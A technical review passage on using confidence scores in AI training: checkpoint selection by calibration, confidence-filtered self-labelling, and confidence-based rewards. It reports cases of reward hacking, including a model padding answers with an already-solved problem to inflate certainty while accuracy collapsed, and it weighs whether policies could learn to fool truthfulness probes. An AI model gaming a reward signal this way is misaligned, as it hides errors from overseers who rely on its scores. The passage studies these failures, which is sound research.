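When developers choose which saved version of a predictor to keep, their choice acts as an outer training loop. If they choose by how good the confidence scores are, they can reward predictable errors even if every version was trained with a stop-gradient. Suppose version A is right on 75% of inputs and always reports 0.75. Version B is right on 95% of one half of the inputs and 5% of the other half, and reports 0.95 and 0.05 respectively. The Brier score is 0.1875 for A and 0.0475 for B, so developers who choose by Brier score would keep B, which makes twice as many errors as A. Developers who choose by ECE could even keep a model that is never right, like the one Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone.

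A single choice among similar checkpoints can do only limited damage. The danger grows when developers compare many different training runs, or copy the best ones and keep training them, as population-based training does. Developers may also restore the incentive inside the training loss if they tune λ, the weight of the confidence loss, by calibration alone, because they may settle on a value high enough to reward answers that are sure to be wrong. Treutlein and Hudson describe a related risk for forecasters, in which a search that compares learning algorithms by total loss would favour those that ignore the stop-gradient and optimise the outcome directly.

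Recent evidence is indirect and concerns confidence in the sense of agreement between answers rather than calibration. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model without using correct answers. They sampled several responses to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that gave the most common answer. Accuracy on new problems at first rose about as fast as it did when they trained with correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Developers who kept the checkpoint with the most agreement would have chosen one from after the decline.

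The choice of selection score matters more than whether the score involves confidence. Berta and colleagues propose choosing when to stop training by refinement error, which does not reward predictable errors.

### Filtering training data by confidence

The effect of a confidence filter depends on where the labels come from. If the labels are correct, the filter changes which examples the model trains on, but a wrong answer still counts as wrong. The model may remain bad at the examples the filter removes. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training language models on less data, uses confidence this way to select questions, and separately offers it as a reward for individual responses. The paper warns that this reward may make an overconfident model reinforce its own errors.

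If a model's training labels are its own predictions, filtering them by confidence reinforces whatever the model was already sure of. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 700 right. Developers keep the 500 most confident labels, of which 475 are right, and train the next version on them. The kept labels are 95% accurate, up from 70% for the full set, which is why the method can work. But the next version learns to repeat the 25 confident errors, which are then likely to pass the filter again. It also gets no correction on the 275 errors the filter removed. Using ConfidNet to adapt a road-scene model carries this risk.

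*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows how such a feedback loop can fail in language models. It compares training on correct answers with training on the model's own majority answers. With majority answers, performance improved briefly and then fell rapidly. The labels had been getting less accurate before the sharp decline, so each round of training made the next round's labels worse.

Removing the wrong majority answers kept performance stable, which is strong evidence that they caused the collapse. However, identifying them required knowing the correct answers. A confidence filter would remove many wrong labels but keep those with high confidence, so this experiment does not show that such a filter would have prevented the collapse.

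CREDO's discrepancy weighting is a milder way of letting confidence influence training, because an outside check still decides which answers are right.

### Confidence as a reward

Developers can also use a frozen estimator's confidence score as a reward for training the predictor. If they reward accurate confidence, for example with 1 minus the Brier score, a wrong answer scored near 0 gets about as much reward as a right answer scored near 1. If they reward high confidence instead, wrong answers with low scores get little reward, and training favors answers that the estimator overrates.

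Most of the recent experiments reward high confidence because they aim to train models without correct answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded self-certainty, a score that measures how far a model's token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. Training a 3-billion-parameter model this way raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training with correct answers.

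In that experiment, the model being trained also computed the score. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model instead, training failed after about 100 updates. The model being trained had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text raised the average certainty, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model computed the score.

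Updating the scorer does not seem to be enough in longer runs. He et al. tested five rewards based on the current model's confidence or agreement, and nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding low entropy (concentrated token probabilities) made the model repeat itself. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, because each additional token lowers that probability. In both cases, training made the text easier to predict without making the answers more accurate.

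Their analysis of majority voting shows why correctness can drop out. If m is the share of responses that give the majority answer, fully optimising the reward in one round changes this share to

m × e^(1/β) / (m × e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right. Suppose 60% of responses give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one. With β = 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls to 15%, 6% and 2%. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round. In an experiment that rewarded confidence on 25 single problems, training strengthened the model's initial preference on 22 and changed whether its main answer was right on only three.

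*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) qualifies the claim that collapse is only a matter of time. It traces collapse to the way an update on one problem affects others, and finds that the risk grows with the number of training problems. Models that were confident from the start never collapsed, even in much longer training. The reward still does not test correctness, because a confident model that avoids collapse can be wrong on particular problems.

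Freezing helps most when it holds the score itself constant, not only the network that computes it. *Conf-Profile* (2025), a method for inferring facts about users without labelled data, rewards agreement with an estimated label and gives more weight to labels with high confidence. It takes this confidence from a frozen reference, so the model can't increase its reward by stating a higher number. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the scorer's weights were frozen, but the policy could still change the score by writing different text.

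A frozen scorer can also work if it measures the right thing well enough. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested frozen reward models in simulated environments and found them sufficient where they already captured the true reward. Where they did not, the policy exploited the error.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a more successful case in a 12-billion-parameter language model. They trained probes on the frozen starting model to estimate whether a claim was false and whether a proposed correction or retraction had dealt with it. They then used the second estimate as a reward, along with checks that the text was readable and relevant. After 360 training steps, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model.

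Most of that reduction came from using the probes while the model was writing. The probes flagged doubtful claims and chose the best of 32 proposed corrections, and inserting these corrections also made later claims more accurate. Without this help, training reduced false claims by 10%. The trained model's responses still averaged about 63 checkable claims, so it did not achieve this by saying less. The same AI model that had labelled the probes' training data also graded the results, so the evaluation might miss errors that the grader and the probes share. Prasad and colleagues conclude that improving the answers was easier for the model than fooling the probes, but note that this could change with more training.
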